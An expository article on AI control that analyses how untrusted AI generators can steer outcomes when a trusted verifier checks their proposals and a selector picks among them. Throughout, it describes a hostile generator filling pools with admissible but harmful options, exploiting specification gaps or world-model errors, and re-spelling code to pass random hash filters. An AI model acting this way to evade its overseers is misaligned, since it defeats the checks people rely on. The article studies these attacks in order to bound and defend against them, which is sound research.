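# Untrusted AI generators and random or threshold selection among verified options

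## How options are proposed, checked and picked

In several designs for safe artificial intelligence (AI), a powerful system called the generator proposes options, and a simpler, trusted arrangement decides which to use. The options might be control programs, molecules or schedules for a power grid. A trusted procedure, the verifier, checks each option against a specification, which formally states what an option must satisfy to count as safe or acceptable. Options that pass are called admissible. A selector then picks one admissible option. It may choose at random, with the same chance for each (random selection), or take the first option that is good enough (threshold selection).

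This pipeline is appealing because nobody has to understand the generator. That matters most when the generator is untrusted, meaning that it may pursue its own aims. The verifier stops any option that breaks the specification, but it cannot detect how the generator chose the candidate pool, the set of options it hands over. An untrusted generator can fill the pool with options that all pass and all serve its own aims, and a fair draw among them then gives no protection. The open questions are how much control over the outcome this gives the generator, and what reduces that control.

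### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names and defines the checking half of the pipeline. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. The verifier provides the guarantee, ideally as a formal proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Otherwise, it provides a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model to cover every potential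 future effect relevant to the specification.

The definition doesn't restrict where the AI came from. If the verifier and world model together establish that an output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system that produced it. Checking an output also takes much less work than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the two to recognising a needle and searching a haystack for it, and they estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore leave the search to a machine far more capable than they are and check the results with a small program they understand.

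### What a specification leaves out

The guarantee covers only what the specification and the world model cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires that the translation behave like the original and contain no security vulnerabilities of certain specified classes. A translation with a vulnerability of another class can still pass. The paper also notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs about the software did not cover.

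Such gaps are hard to close because people usually want to rule out harm, which is hard to define formally. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about edge cases. Designers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that correlates with harm in ordinary conditions. Optimisation can break that correlation, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale whose top level encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Their near-term suggestions are far below that level and include a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

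They answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help to draft and criticise specifications. Designers can also aim for a conservative specification that only safe options can meet, though this would exclude many good options. If a specification really did rule out every unsafe option, it would not matter for safety who proposed the options. Untrusted generators become a problem when unsafe options can meet the specification.

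Errors in the world model add to the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a hundred-step plan is safe with probability at least about 90%. The calculation assumes that the error rate holds for whichever plan is proposed, but a generator with information about where the model is wrong can choose plans that lead to those situations.

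### Why anyone would pick at random

Ranking the admissible options by usefulness and taking the best is risky when the specification is incomplete, even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a city ranks control programs for its water pumps by how little electricity they use, and the specification covers only water pressure. If one admissible program in a thousand never flushes the pipes, it may well rank first, because flushing uses electricity. Choosing the best option favors options that exploit gaps in the specification, because they skip work that the others do.

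A random pick from the same thousand programs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the bad one. The case for random selection rests entirely on this low probability, and it requires that an ordinary process produced the pool. The base distribution is the distribution of options that a trusted, ordinary generator would produce. The harmful share, written ε, is the probability that an admissible option drawn from it is harmful. Random selection from the base distribution carries this risk whatever gaps the specification has, known or unknown.

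A purely random draw sacrifices usefulness, though. The quantilizer is a compromise that ranks the options in a base distribution by usefulness and draws at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* at 100% it is a plain lottery, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a selector that takes the best option. Its expected harm is bounded relative to the base distribution. Threshold selection has a similar purpose, since the search stops once an option is good enough instead of continuing towards extremes. Dalrymple and colleagues apply a version of this idea by ruling out unbounded scores in their specifications. A system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends.

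### One hundred programs for the water pumps

Suppose an AI system now writes the pump programs. It submits 100 of them, each with a proof that pressure stays within the limits, and the verifier confirms every proof. The programs differ in their schedules, structure and electricity use, but all of them get their demand forecasts from the same outside service, which the AI will later be able to influence. The specification has no clause about this service. The selector picks one program at random, with equal chances for each, and the city will depend on the service whichever program is picked.

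If the city's own engineers had written the pool, perhaps one admissible program in a hundred would have had this dependence, and the lottery would have had a 1% chance of picking it. With the AI's pool, that chance is 100%. Threshold selection is even easier to exploit because the generator also controls the order of submission. It can put one planted program first in the queue, and if that program meets the threshold, the other 99 don't need the dependence.

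A defender of guaranteed safe AI could rightly reply that a proper world model would include the forecasting service. For parts of the world that are hard to predict, such as human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a model that lists a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that holds for all of them. A pump program with such a proof would keep pressure within limits whatever forecasts arrived, which would defeat an AI that aimed to burst pipes. But an AI could still use the forecasts to decide which reservoir runs low before a dry week, or how hard each pump works and therefore when it fails, while keeping pressure within those limits. If the engineers then banned outside services, a generator that knew the new specification would look for another weakness that all 100 programs could share, so the ban would help only if the specification had no other gaps.

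### Christiano's hostile genie

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this worry in two 2010 posts on the forum LessWrong, before the current terms were in use. His *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes how to run a hostile AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer execute a program without learning anything about it. The AI's output is released only if it passes an automatic test. People can therefore ask for the answer to a problem that has a single verifiable one and look only at output that passes, but Christiano conceded that when a problem has several solutions, the AI influences people by choosing which one to provide.

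One commenter under the post objected that proofs about an AI serve to preserve its programmers' good intentions, which remain necessary "beyond the parts that are proved". A finished system from a hostile source would therefore need much stronger proofs. Someone replied that the real question was whether anyone has a formal language expressive enough to describe friendliness, which leads back to the specification. The objection applies well beyond encrypted boxes. Engineers who prove that a pump controller keeps pressure within limits rely on ordinary goodwill for everything else about it. If the controller comes from an untrusted generator, they can't rely on that goodwill, even if the proof is the same.

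The follow-up, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), replaces the AI with a genie that is far smarter than all human scientists together, hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. The filter lets through only solutions to a problem with machine-checkable constraints, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano immediately rejected this arrangement because a valid proof could still carry an encoded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. He wanted an answer that the genie could not influence at all, and proposed to extract one through a long series of yes-or-no questions. He later marked this scheme as not working.

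A commenter restated the aim without the genie. The proof checker already deals with incorrect information, so the remaining problem is correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano also made clear that an answer nobody hand-picked is still dangerous if solutions in general are dangerous, as they would be if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity. If a share ε of solutions is harmful, removing the generator's influence reduces the risk to ε but no lower.

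### Two designs from 2026

Engineers now pair untrusted proposers with trusted checkers for practical reasons, such as speed. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for tasks with hard limits, such as running a household battery or deciding which power stations to switch on. A trusted solver can handle these tasks, but slowly, so an AI drafts the next several actions. A verifier simulates the draft and cuts it off at the first action that would break a constraint. A second check keeps the longest remaining stretch whose cost, plus the estimated cost of finishing from there, stays within a set tolerance of the estimated cost of finishing from the present state. The controller carries out that stretch, or calls the solver if none qualifies. This is a form of threshold selection because a draft has to meet the cost tolerance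 but doesn't have to be the best option.

The checks prevented constraint violations even under attack. One language model broke the battery's constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly, and in none behind the verifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the verifier, the cost estimates and the fallback solver also broke none, and only forced the system to call the solver at every step. Attackers that kept within the constraints and tried to raise costs had slightly more success. A trained one raised the extra cost on the battery task to 57% when it acted directly and to 1.4% behind the checks. On the power-station task, an attacker with no limit on its spending used up the nominal cost allowance, again without breaking a constraint. With an ordinary language model as proposer, that task ran almost three times as fast, at about 2% extra cost.

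The certificate guarantees that every action the controller applies is feasible, and it bounds the extra cost relative to the trusted solver. It assumes that the solver can always supply a feasible action and that the cost estimates are off by no more than a known amount. Zhou and colleagues write that the proposer determines which drafts go through, "never whether the system is safe", where safe means free of constraint violations. For the water pumps, though, the harm comes from which drafts go through. A plan that is feasible and low-cost but depends on the wrong forecasting service would pass both checks.

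In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) lets the untrusted AI propose changes to the specification itself. Its rules have the form "when A happens, B must follow within a set time, with at least a set probability". For example, a low-oxygen alarm in a hospital must lead to a recorded intervention. Such rules need revising as conditions change. The designer fixes a protected core that no revision may change, which in this example is the critical alarms and the required response. A trusted governor discards proposals that alter the core, selects at most one of the rest, and tests it on data that arrive after the selection. The revision takes effect only if the test shows that its success rate is high enough, both overall and on the protected cases.

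The second half of that test is essential. In simulations where every protected case failed and protected cases made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, a governor that checked only the overall rate accepted the revision in all 200 runs at each setting. With the separate test on protected cases, it accepted none. In a semi-synthetic hospital example, the AI proposed widening the time allowed for an intervention. The wider rule passed the overall test because it succeeded for 95.3% of all alarms, although it succeeded for only 60.8% of critical ones. The proposer was a simple statistical model that ranked revisions by expected overall success and had no access to the rate for protected cases, so the failure did not require hostility. Because the data are artificial, the runs show how this failure can happen but not how often it happens in real hospitals.

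Lanotte's certificate caps the probability that the system will ever, over its whole lifetime, activate a revision whose underlying success rate during its test was too low. It does not cover what happens after activation, because two processes can produce identical records up to that moment and differ afterwards. Any promise about the future therefore needs a separate assumption that conditions stay stable, and that assumption can clearly fail if an AI can influence a component later. Protection for rare cases also takes a long time to establish. If 1% of cases are critical, Lanotte calculates that the governor must expect to observe about 92,800 cases to collect the 928 faultless critical ones that a 90% standard requires. The designer also has to name the critical cases before deployment, since the framework does not infer them.

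## How much control the generator has over the outcome

In the pump example, the lottery's risk was 1% with the engineers' pool and 100% with the AI's. Many arrangements fall between these two, because the generator has some influence over the pool but not full control over it. Elementary probability gives the risk in those cases too. This section assumes a harmful share ε of 1 in 10,000 to keep the arithmetic easy, but the real share for any task has to be measured.

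### Honest, hostile and filtered pools

An honest pool consists of *n* independent draws from the admissible options in the base distribution. The selector picks each option with probability 1/*n*, and each option is harmful with probability ε, so the total chance of harm is *n* × (1/*n*) × ε = ε. Pool size doesn't change this total, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a harmful option but each option is less likely to be picked. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a pool of 100 contains a harmful option about 1% of the time, and that option has a 1% chance of being picked, so the total chance of harm is still about 1 in 10,000.

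A hostile generator that writes the whole pool can make every option harmful, which makes both ε and the sum equal to 1. The generator only needs to find one harmful option that passes the verifier, since it can fill the rest of the pool with small variations of that option.

Suppose a trusted sampler makes *N* honest admissible draws, and the untrusted generator sees them all and forwards *n* of them to the selector. The generator can't write options, but it can choose which ones to discard. Let *H* be the number of harmful options among the *N* draws. At worst, the generator forwards as many harmful options as fit in the *n* places, and the chance of harm is min(*H*, *n*)/*n*. The average of *H* is *N*ε, so the average of min(*H*, *n*) is at most *N*ε and at most *n*. The probability of harm is therefore at most min(1, *N*ε/*n*).

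With a pool of 100 and *N* = 10,000, the generator draws one harmful option on average, and the risk is about 1%, a hundred times the risk from an honest generator. With *N* = 1,000,000, it draws 100 on average, just enough to fill the pool. The bound is then 100%, but the actual risk is about 96% because the number of harmful draws varies, with a standard deviation of about 10. If only 90 turn up, harmless options fill the other ten places, and a surplus in another run can't make up for that. With 1.2 million draws, the generator can almost always fill the pool with harmful options, and the risk is above 99%.

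The bound depends only on the ratio of *N* to *n*, so a designer can lower it by giving the generator fewer draws or requiring it to forward more of them. A generator that must forward half of its draws can at most double the risk, while one that may forward just one of 10,000 draws will find a harmful one 63% of the time.

All of this requires someone trustworthy to make and count the draws. A generator that samples in private can draw a million options and report 200. If it can write a harmful option directly, it doesn't need to sample at all.

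Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied a closely related problem. Someone receives independent draws from a source distribution, picks one by any rule, and wants the result to follow a different target distribution. If the target makes no option more than *M* times as likely as the source does, *M* × ln(1/δ) draws are enough to hit the target exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number needed grows in proportion to *M*. The method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of its likelihood under the target to its likelihood under the source.

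For a generator that aims only at the harmful options, *M* is 1/ε, or 10,000, and about 46,000 draws give it a 99% chance of success. But the result covers any target within the ratio, so a generator could aim for pump programs that resemble the engineers' in length, style and electricity use and differ only in where they get their forecasts. Its picks would then look the same as honest ones on the ordinary measures.

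### A bound that covers every process

The filter is one case of a more general rule. The density ratio *R* of a process is the largest factor by which it makes any option more likely than the base distribution does. The chance of harm is the sum of the probabilities that the process gives to the harmful options. Each of these is at most *R* times that option's base probability, and the base probabilities of the harmful options add up to ε, so the chance of harm is at most *R*ε.

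For the filter, *R* is *N*/*n*. An option with base probability *p* appears *Np* times on average among the draws. Each copy that the generator forwards wins with probability 1/*n*, so the option's chance of winning is at most *Np*/*n*. The general bound is then *N*ε/*n*, as before.

The argument works even if nobody knows which options are harmful or where the specification has gaps. It also extends to harms of different sizes. If each option's harm is measured by a number that is never negative, the expected harm under the process is at most *R* times the expected harm under the base distribution.

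The limit has to hold for every option, because a limit on the average permits far more harm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution departs from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio for each option, weighted by how often the process picks that option. A process that picks a harmful option half the time can have a KL divergence of only 5.6 bits from a base distribution with ε at 1 in 10,000. If the limit were 5.6 bits for every option, *R* would be 50 and the chance of harm would be at most 0.5%.

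A bound on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is even looser when ε is small. A 5% bound allows the chance of harm to rise from 0.01% to 5.01%.

### Quantilizers and the source of the base distribution

The best-known use of the general bound is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives options below its cut-off probability zero. The options in the top fraction *q* had a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to one. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before (the probability of an option that straddles the cut-off is multiplied by less), so *R* = 1/*q* and the chance of harm is at most ε/*q*.

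MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same result for expected cost. Drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. If ε is 1 in 10,000, drawing from the top 1% carries at most a 1% chance of harm, which it reaches if every harmful option ranks in the top 1%.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the most useful rule with such a guarantee. A rule with a density ratio of at most 1/*q* gives no option more than 1/*q* times its base probability. The most useful rule within that limit gives the best option as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A rule that exceeds the limit for even one option loses the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that option.

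MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the density ratios of separate decisions multiply. If two actions are drawn independently, each from the top 10%, a particular pair can be 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harms of the separate actions add up, the expected total is still at most 10 times what it would be under the base distribution. That limit fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as two pump settings that are safe separately but burst a pipe together.

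MIRI also says that quantilization depends strongly on how people specify the base distribution, which is its main weakness when the generator is untrusted. Taylor's theorem compares the quantilizer's output with the distribution it draws from. If the generator supplies that distribution and chooses the harmful share ε′, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a harmful output is at most ε′/*q*. Once ε′ reaches *q*, this limit is at least 1 and so rules nothing out. A generator facing a 1% quantilizer can therefore supply a pool that is 99% harmless, ensure that the harmful 1% ranks at the top, and get a harmful option every time. An inspector who could recognise harm on sight and checked 20 random options from a large pool like this would find a harmful one only 18% of the time.

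An obvious remedy is to take the base distribution from people, by training a model to imitate trusted operators and then quantilizing over its predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even when nobody is hostile. They study reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to earn reward, with a KL penalty added for straying from a base policy. Developers of leading chatbots train them this way, with a predictive model as the base policy.

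Training an imitator makes it give reasonable probability to whatever the operators do, but doesn't guarantee that it gives negligible probability to what they would never do. In a simple example by Cohen and colleagues, the trusted policy never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with some small probability. A selector that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy. A quantilizer can make such an action more likely. If the imitator gives a 1% probability to an action the operators would never take, and that action ranks first, a 1% quantilizer always picks it.

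Their main theorem explains why imitators keep such probabilities. It considers an ideal predictor that treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the operators and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts that the operators will pursue maximum reward. Past data can't separate the two. The rival is longer by only Δ bits, the code needed to describe the event, the goal and a search for a good policy, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to near-maximum reward with a divergence of about Δ bits, however safe the operators were. More training data helps very little. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

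The theorem describes an ideal predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. They fine-tuned an agent against Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The experiment doesn't test the argument's claim that near-maximum reward comes from simple policies. As an alternative, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version needs too much computation to run, and nobody has the tools to test the idea yet.

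### Measuring control in bits

Density ratios multiply, so it is often easier to work with their logarithms. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a logarithmic measure for any process that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of all possible outcomes that the process would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. A share of one eighth gives three bits. The share must be calculated relative to a prior measure of what would happen without steering.

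The base distribution can serve as that measure for an untrusted generator. Selection power is then how much the generator can raise the probability of the outcomes it wants, expressed as a factor or in bits. To make harm certain, the generator has to raise its probability from ε to 1, which takes log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 13.3 bits when ε is 1 in 10,000. Each bit the designer removes halves the maximum risk. The figures below are for the generator that filters honest draws down to a pool of 100.

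| Honest draws the generator sees | Factor (*N*/*n*) | Bits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 96% |

If half of all admissible options are harmful, the generator needs only one bit of selection power to ensure a harmful outcome, so limiting it to one bit would do nothing. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the same limit would keep the risk at 2 in 10,000. The limit therefore helps only if the specification already excludes most harmful options, so that ε, the fraction of admissible options that are harmful, is small.

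Bits also add up along a pipeline. A generator that filters 10,000 draws down to 100 contributes 6.6 bits, and a quantilizer that takes the top 1% of the result contributes another 6.6. Together they reach the 13.3 bits needed for harm to be certain. If a harmful option would rank first, the actual chance of harm is 63%, which is the chance that the 10,000 draws include such an option. With either stage alone, the risk would have been at most 1%.

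The measure ignores effort and side effects. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin and builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star, to keep checking that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, it has exerted slightly less than one bit of optimization power. Others objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and the resources a search uses. These omissions are acceptable for a safety bound, which concerns how probable the harm becomes. But they mean that limiting computing power does not limit the number of bits. In another commenter's example, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. Similarly, a generator that happens to know where the world model is wrong may need hardly any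 search.

Another objection in the same discussion is that the space of possible outcomes is often unbounded. Someone looking for a short program can count all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten gigabytes, and these counts differ enormously for the same task. Using a base distribution avoids the counting, but the number of bits then depends on which distribution people choose.

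### What the selection rule changes

The number of harmful options a generator needs to plant depends on how the selector chooses. Suppose a pool of 100 admissible options contains one harmful option, and the generator controls the order of the queue and how useful each option appears.

| Selection rule | Chance of harm with one harmful option | Harmful options needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|
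| Random selection from all 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | up to 10% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | up to 100% | 1 |
| Threshold selection in the generator's order | up to 100% | 1 |
| Most useful option | up to 100% | 1 |

Random selection is the hardest to exploit because it ignores both order and score. Its advantage is just as large when the generator can only filter honest draws. With 10,000 draws, such a generator gets a harmful option selected about 1% of the time when one of 100 options is picked at random, and 63% of the time under threshold selection if the harmful option meets the threshold.

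A trusted party can improve threshold selection by shuffling the queue. The first option to meet the threshold is then a random pick among all those that meet it, so if 20 of the 100 do, the harmful one has a 5% chance of being selected. But a generator that writes the pool can make the other 99 options slightly too poor to qualify.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a rule that combines a threshold with a random pick, for an agent that sees a false reward in some states of its environment. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches the threshold and stays there. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward is close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the total. Softmax and epsilon-greedy, two common rules that add randomness but still favour the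 highest observed reward, have no comparable guarantee. The paper draws an analogy with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on randomly ordered lists but can be slow on others, so programmers often shuffle the list first. Shuffling works for sorting because only the order of the list can be bad, but an untrusted generator also controls which options are on the list.

Under random selection, the generator has to commit to its pool before anyone makes the random choice. If it can predict the winning position, it needs only one harmful option, as under threshold selection. Small risks also accumulate with repeated use. If a city drew a new pump program every day from pools with one harmful option in 100, it would have a 97% chance of picking at least one harmful program within a year. With honest pools, where one option in 10,000 is harmful, the chance would be 3.6%.

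### Adversaries that see the draws

The generator that filters honest draws sees them before it acts, which gives it an advantage over one that can only influence how the options arise. Statisticians make the same distinction for data that someone has tampered with. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) defines an oblivious adversary as one that can corrupt only the distribution the data come from, and an adaptive adversary as one that sees the particular sample and can fit its corruption to it. The paper proves that the two are effectively equivalent for one broad class of algorithms, and for all algorithms when the adversary can only add data.

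*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) extends the equivalence to every type of corruption, but requires a larger sample. The method is to collect polynomially more data than an algorithm needs to work against an oblivious adversary, then run that algorithm on a uniformly random subsample. The adaptive adversary then has to choose its corruptions without knowing which data points the algorithm will use. This protects the algorithm as long as the adversary can corrupt only a limited part of the sample. If a generator wrote the whole pool, a random subsample would be no better than the rest.

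*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows a limit to the equivalence. A learner receives samples from an unknown distribution in a known class and has to estimate it. An adversary can add or remove a fixed fraction of the samples, and the learner succeeds if it can bring its error down to a constant multiple of that fraction. The paper gives a class that can be learned from unaltered samples, and also when an oblivious adversary mixes extra material into the source. But every learner fails on this class if the adversary sees the sample before adding or removing points, even if the adversary doesn't know the underlying distribution.

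The proof shows that the adversary can make samples from clearly different distributions look alike. It can do this by deleting the points that distinguish them. An adversary that can only add points can get the same effect by inserting the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from the other distribution's sample.

The two papers are compatible because the larger sample that Blanc and Valiant's method requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, and Lechner and colleagues use distributions with no limit on that number. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as somewhat contrived, but they also cite work by Canonne and colleagues (2023) that found a smaller gap in a natural problem, testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Programs can be any length, so some generators could realistically have an unbounded range of options. But the theorem is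 about estimating a whole distribution, and a selector only has to pick one option.

When only one option is picked, how much an adversary gains from seeing the draws depends on the selection rule. Suppose an adversary can corrupt 5% of a pool of 20 options, and its harmful option always ranks first. If it corrupts the source, each option has a 5% chance of being harmful, so some pools contain no harmful option by luck. If it corrupts the finished pool, it replaces exactly one option. A uniform random pick is harmful about 5% of the time in both cases. Picking the top-ranked option gives a harmful one 64% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

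## Limiting one generator with random constraints and narrow answers

The limits in the previous section require someone trustworthy to make or count the draws. This may be impossible for a hard task, because the untrusted generator may be the only system that can find an admissible option. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to introduce randomness even in that case. People add a random requirement that is unrelated to the task and to the generator's aims, so most of the options that serve those aims fail it.

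### The hashed subset

Fischer imagines a powerful optimiser that receives a function scoring every possible output and returns an output with a very good score. It may still use its own criteria to choose among the good outputs. People will accept any output whose score passes a threshold. Let *S* be the set of these acceptable outputs and *D* the dangerous ones among them.

Once the task is fixed, people randomly pick a hash function, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1. They accept only outputs numbered 0. About one output in *m* qualifies, and anyone can check a submission quickly. Fischer took the idea from blockchains, where computers compete to find data whose hash meets an arbitrary condition.

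The generator needs to know the hash function to search efficiently. This knowledge doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns which options exist, not which ones the generator can find. It would therefore hold even against an all-powerful generator. But the generator must not influence the choice of hash function, or it could arrange for one that lets a particular dangerous option through.

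The hash function must come from a family in which each output is equally likely to get any of the *m* numbers and the numbers given to any two outputs are independent. Simple arithmetic formulas achieve this. For outputs of 1,000 bits, a standard family needs about 2,000 random bits, whereas a completely random subset would need a separate random decision for each of 2^1000 strings.

Fischer proves two claims. The first is that the chance that at least one dangerous option survives is at most |*D*|/*m*. Each dangerous option survives with probability 1/*m*, and the chance that at least one survives is never more than the sum of these probabilities.

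The second claim is that the chance of no acceptable option surviving is below *m*/|*S*|. The number of survivors averages |*S*|/*m*. Each option adds (1/*m*)(1 − 1/*m*) to the variance, and because any two options survive independently, the total variance is (|*S*|/*m*)(1 − 1/*m*). By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity differs from its average by *t* or more is at most its variance divided by *t*². Having no survivors means differing from the average by |*S*|/*m*, so its chance is at most (*m*/|*S*|)(1 − 1/*m*).

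Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous options and a trillion acceptable ones, and *m* is 10 million. The chance that any dangerous option survives is at most 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%. About 100,000 acceptable options survive on average, and the chance that none does is below 1 in 100,000. Increasing *m* lowers the first risk but raises the second.

| *m* | Average number of survivors | A dangerous option survives (at most) | No acceptable option survives (below) |
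|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 million | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |

The first claim is a case of the density-ratio bound. No acceptable option can win with a probability above 1/*m*, and a uniform draw from *S* would give it 1/|*S*|, so the ratio is at most |*S*|/*m*, which is 100,000 in the example, or 16.6 bits of selection power. Multiplying this maximum ratio by the harmful share, |*D*|/|*S*|, gives |*D*|/*m* again. As *m* approaches |*S*|, the method approaches a uniform draw from the acceptable options, which Fischer compares to a quantilizer whose top fraction is exactly *S*.

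The method takes extra work, because a generator that can only produce acceptable options and test their hashes one by one needs about *m* attempts. Fischer suggests that a smaller *m* might be enough against a generator of limited ability, since a few dangerous options could survive and still be too hard to find. This assumes that a larger *m* makes harmless survivors no harder to find than dangerous ones, an assumption he had not examined in detail. He regards the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such a generator.

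### Whether dangerous options are rare

This approach depends on *D* being much smaller than *S*. Fischer argues that an output is dangerous because something chose it to serve another goal, not by accident, and that outputs that serve a difficult goal well are rare. A plan to take over the world is extremely hard to devise, so he expects *D* to be many orders of magnitude smaller than *S*.

He restricts this argument to modest tasks. If people ask the AI running a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips, most plans that succeed will be dangerous, whoever proposes them. One commenter doubted that the assumption holds for any task big enough to protect the world from hostile AI, since such tasks usually involve deploying technology that could itself take over the world. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

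Someone also has to set *m* without knowing |*S*| or |*D*|, which Fischer calls the key challenge. He suggests estimating |*S*| from easier problems with known solutions, and perhaps estimating |*D*| by asking the generator for dangerous outputs under different values of *m* and discarding them. But a generator could make *D* look small by falsely reporting that it found none.

The risk depends on the number of dangerous options, not only on their share of the total. If the example had a billion dangerous options instead of 1,000, they would be only 0.1% of the acceptable options. But with *m* at 10 million, about 100 of them would survive, and the generator could submit one. Raising *m* to 100 billion would reduce the risk to 1%, but with up to a 10% chance of no answer.

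### Irrelevant variation and canonical forms

*S* and *D* count written strings, and people can write the same program in a great many ways. Suppose the AI from the earlier example writes a pump program that depends on the outside forecasting service. If the hash isn't 0, the AI can change a word in a comment and try again. After about 10 million tries, which take a computer a few seconds, it will probably have a version that passes. Bitcoin miners similarly vary a meaningless number until the hash of their data qualifies. The random requirement then restricts the program's wording, while the AI still chooses its behaviour.

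Thirty free yes-or-no choices of layout give each program about a billion spellings. A thousand dangerous designs then become a trillion dangerous strings, and about 100,000 of them survive when *m* is 10 million. If every design had equally many spellings, raising *m* by a factor of a billion would restore the original guarantee. But under a cap on total length, shorter programs leave more room for comments, and ten spare characters from an alphabet of 64 allow about 10^18 spellings. A pump program that never flushes the pipes is probably shorter than the others because it leaves out a step. It could therefore account for nearly all acceptable strings despite being one design in a thousand, and no value of *m* would help in that case.

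A canonical form is a single prescribed way of writing each option. The verifier could reject any program that has comments, departs from a fixed layout, or doesn't name its variables by order of appearance. Each design then counts roughly once, and the AI can no longer search through different ways of writing the same design. Fischer mentioned this possibility in a discussion of hostile compilers. The other commenter had suggested random style rules, such as using only three registers or declaring variables as late as possible. Such rules alone would do little, because a capable generator could usually make the program it wanted fit them.

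Canonical forms remove only the variation that their designers thought of. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so an AI can still add calculations that have no effect. A narrower output format reduces this variation. For example, if the output is a table that gives each of 12 pumps one of four speeds for every hour of the day, each schedule can be written in only one way. But a harmful schedule may work equally well with any speeds in 12 particular entries of the 288, so it would have 4^12, or about 17 million, versions. With *m* at 10 million, one or two of them would survive on average. A canonical form can't merge these versions because they differ in what the pumps do, so *m* has to be large enough to cover them.

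### Gwern's objection

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in a comment on Fischer's post that the assumption about rarity is usually false. Computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them, so a generator could escape just by leaving something out, without any elaborate plot.

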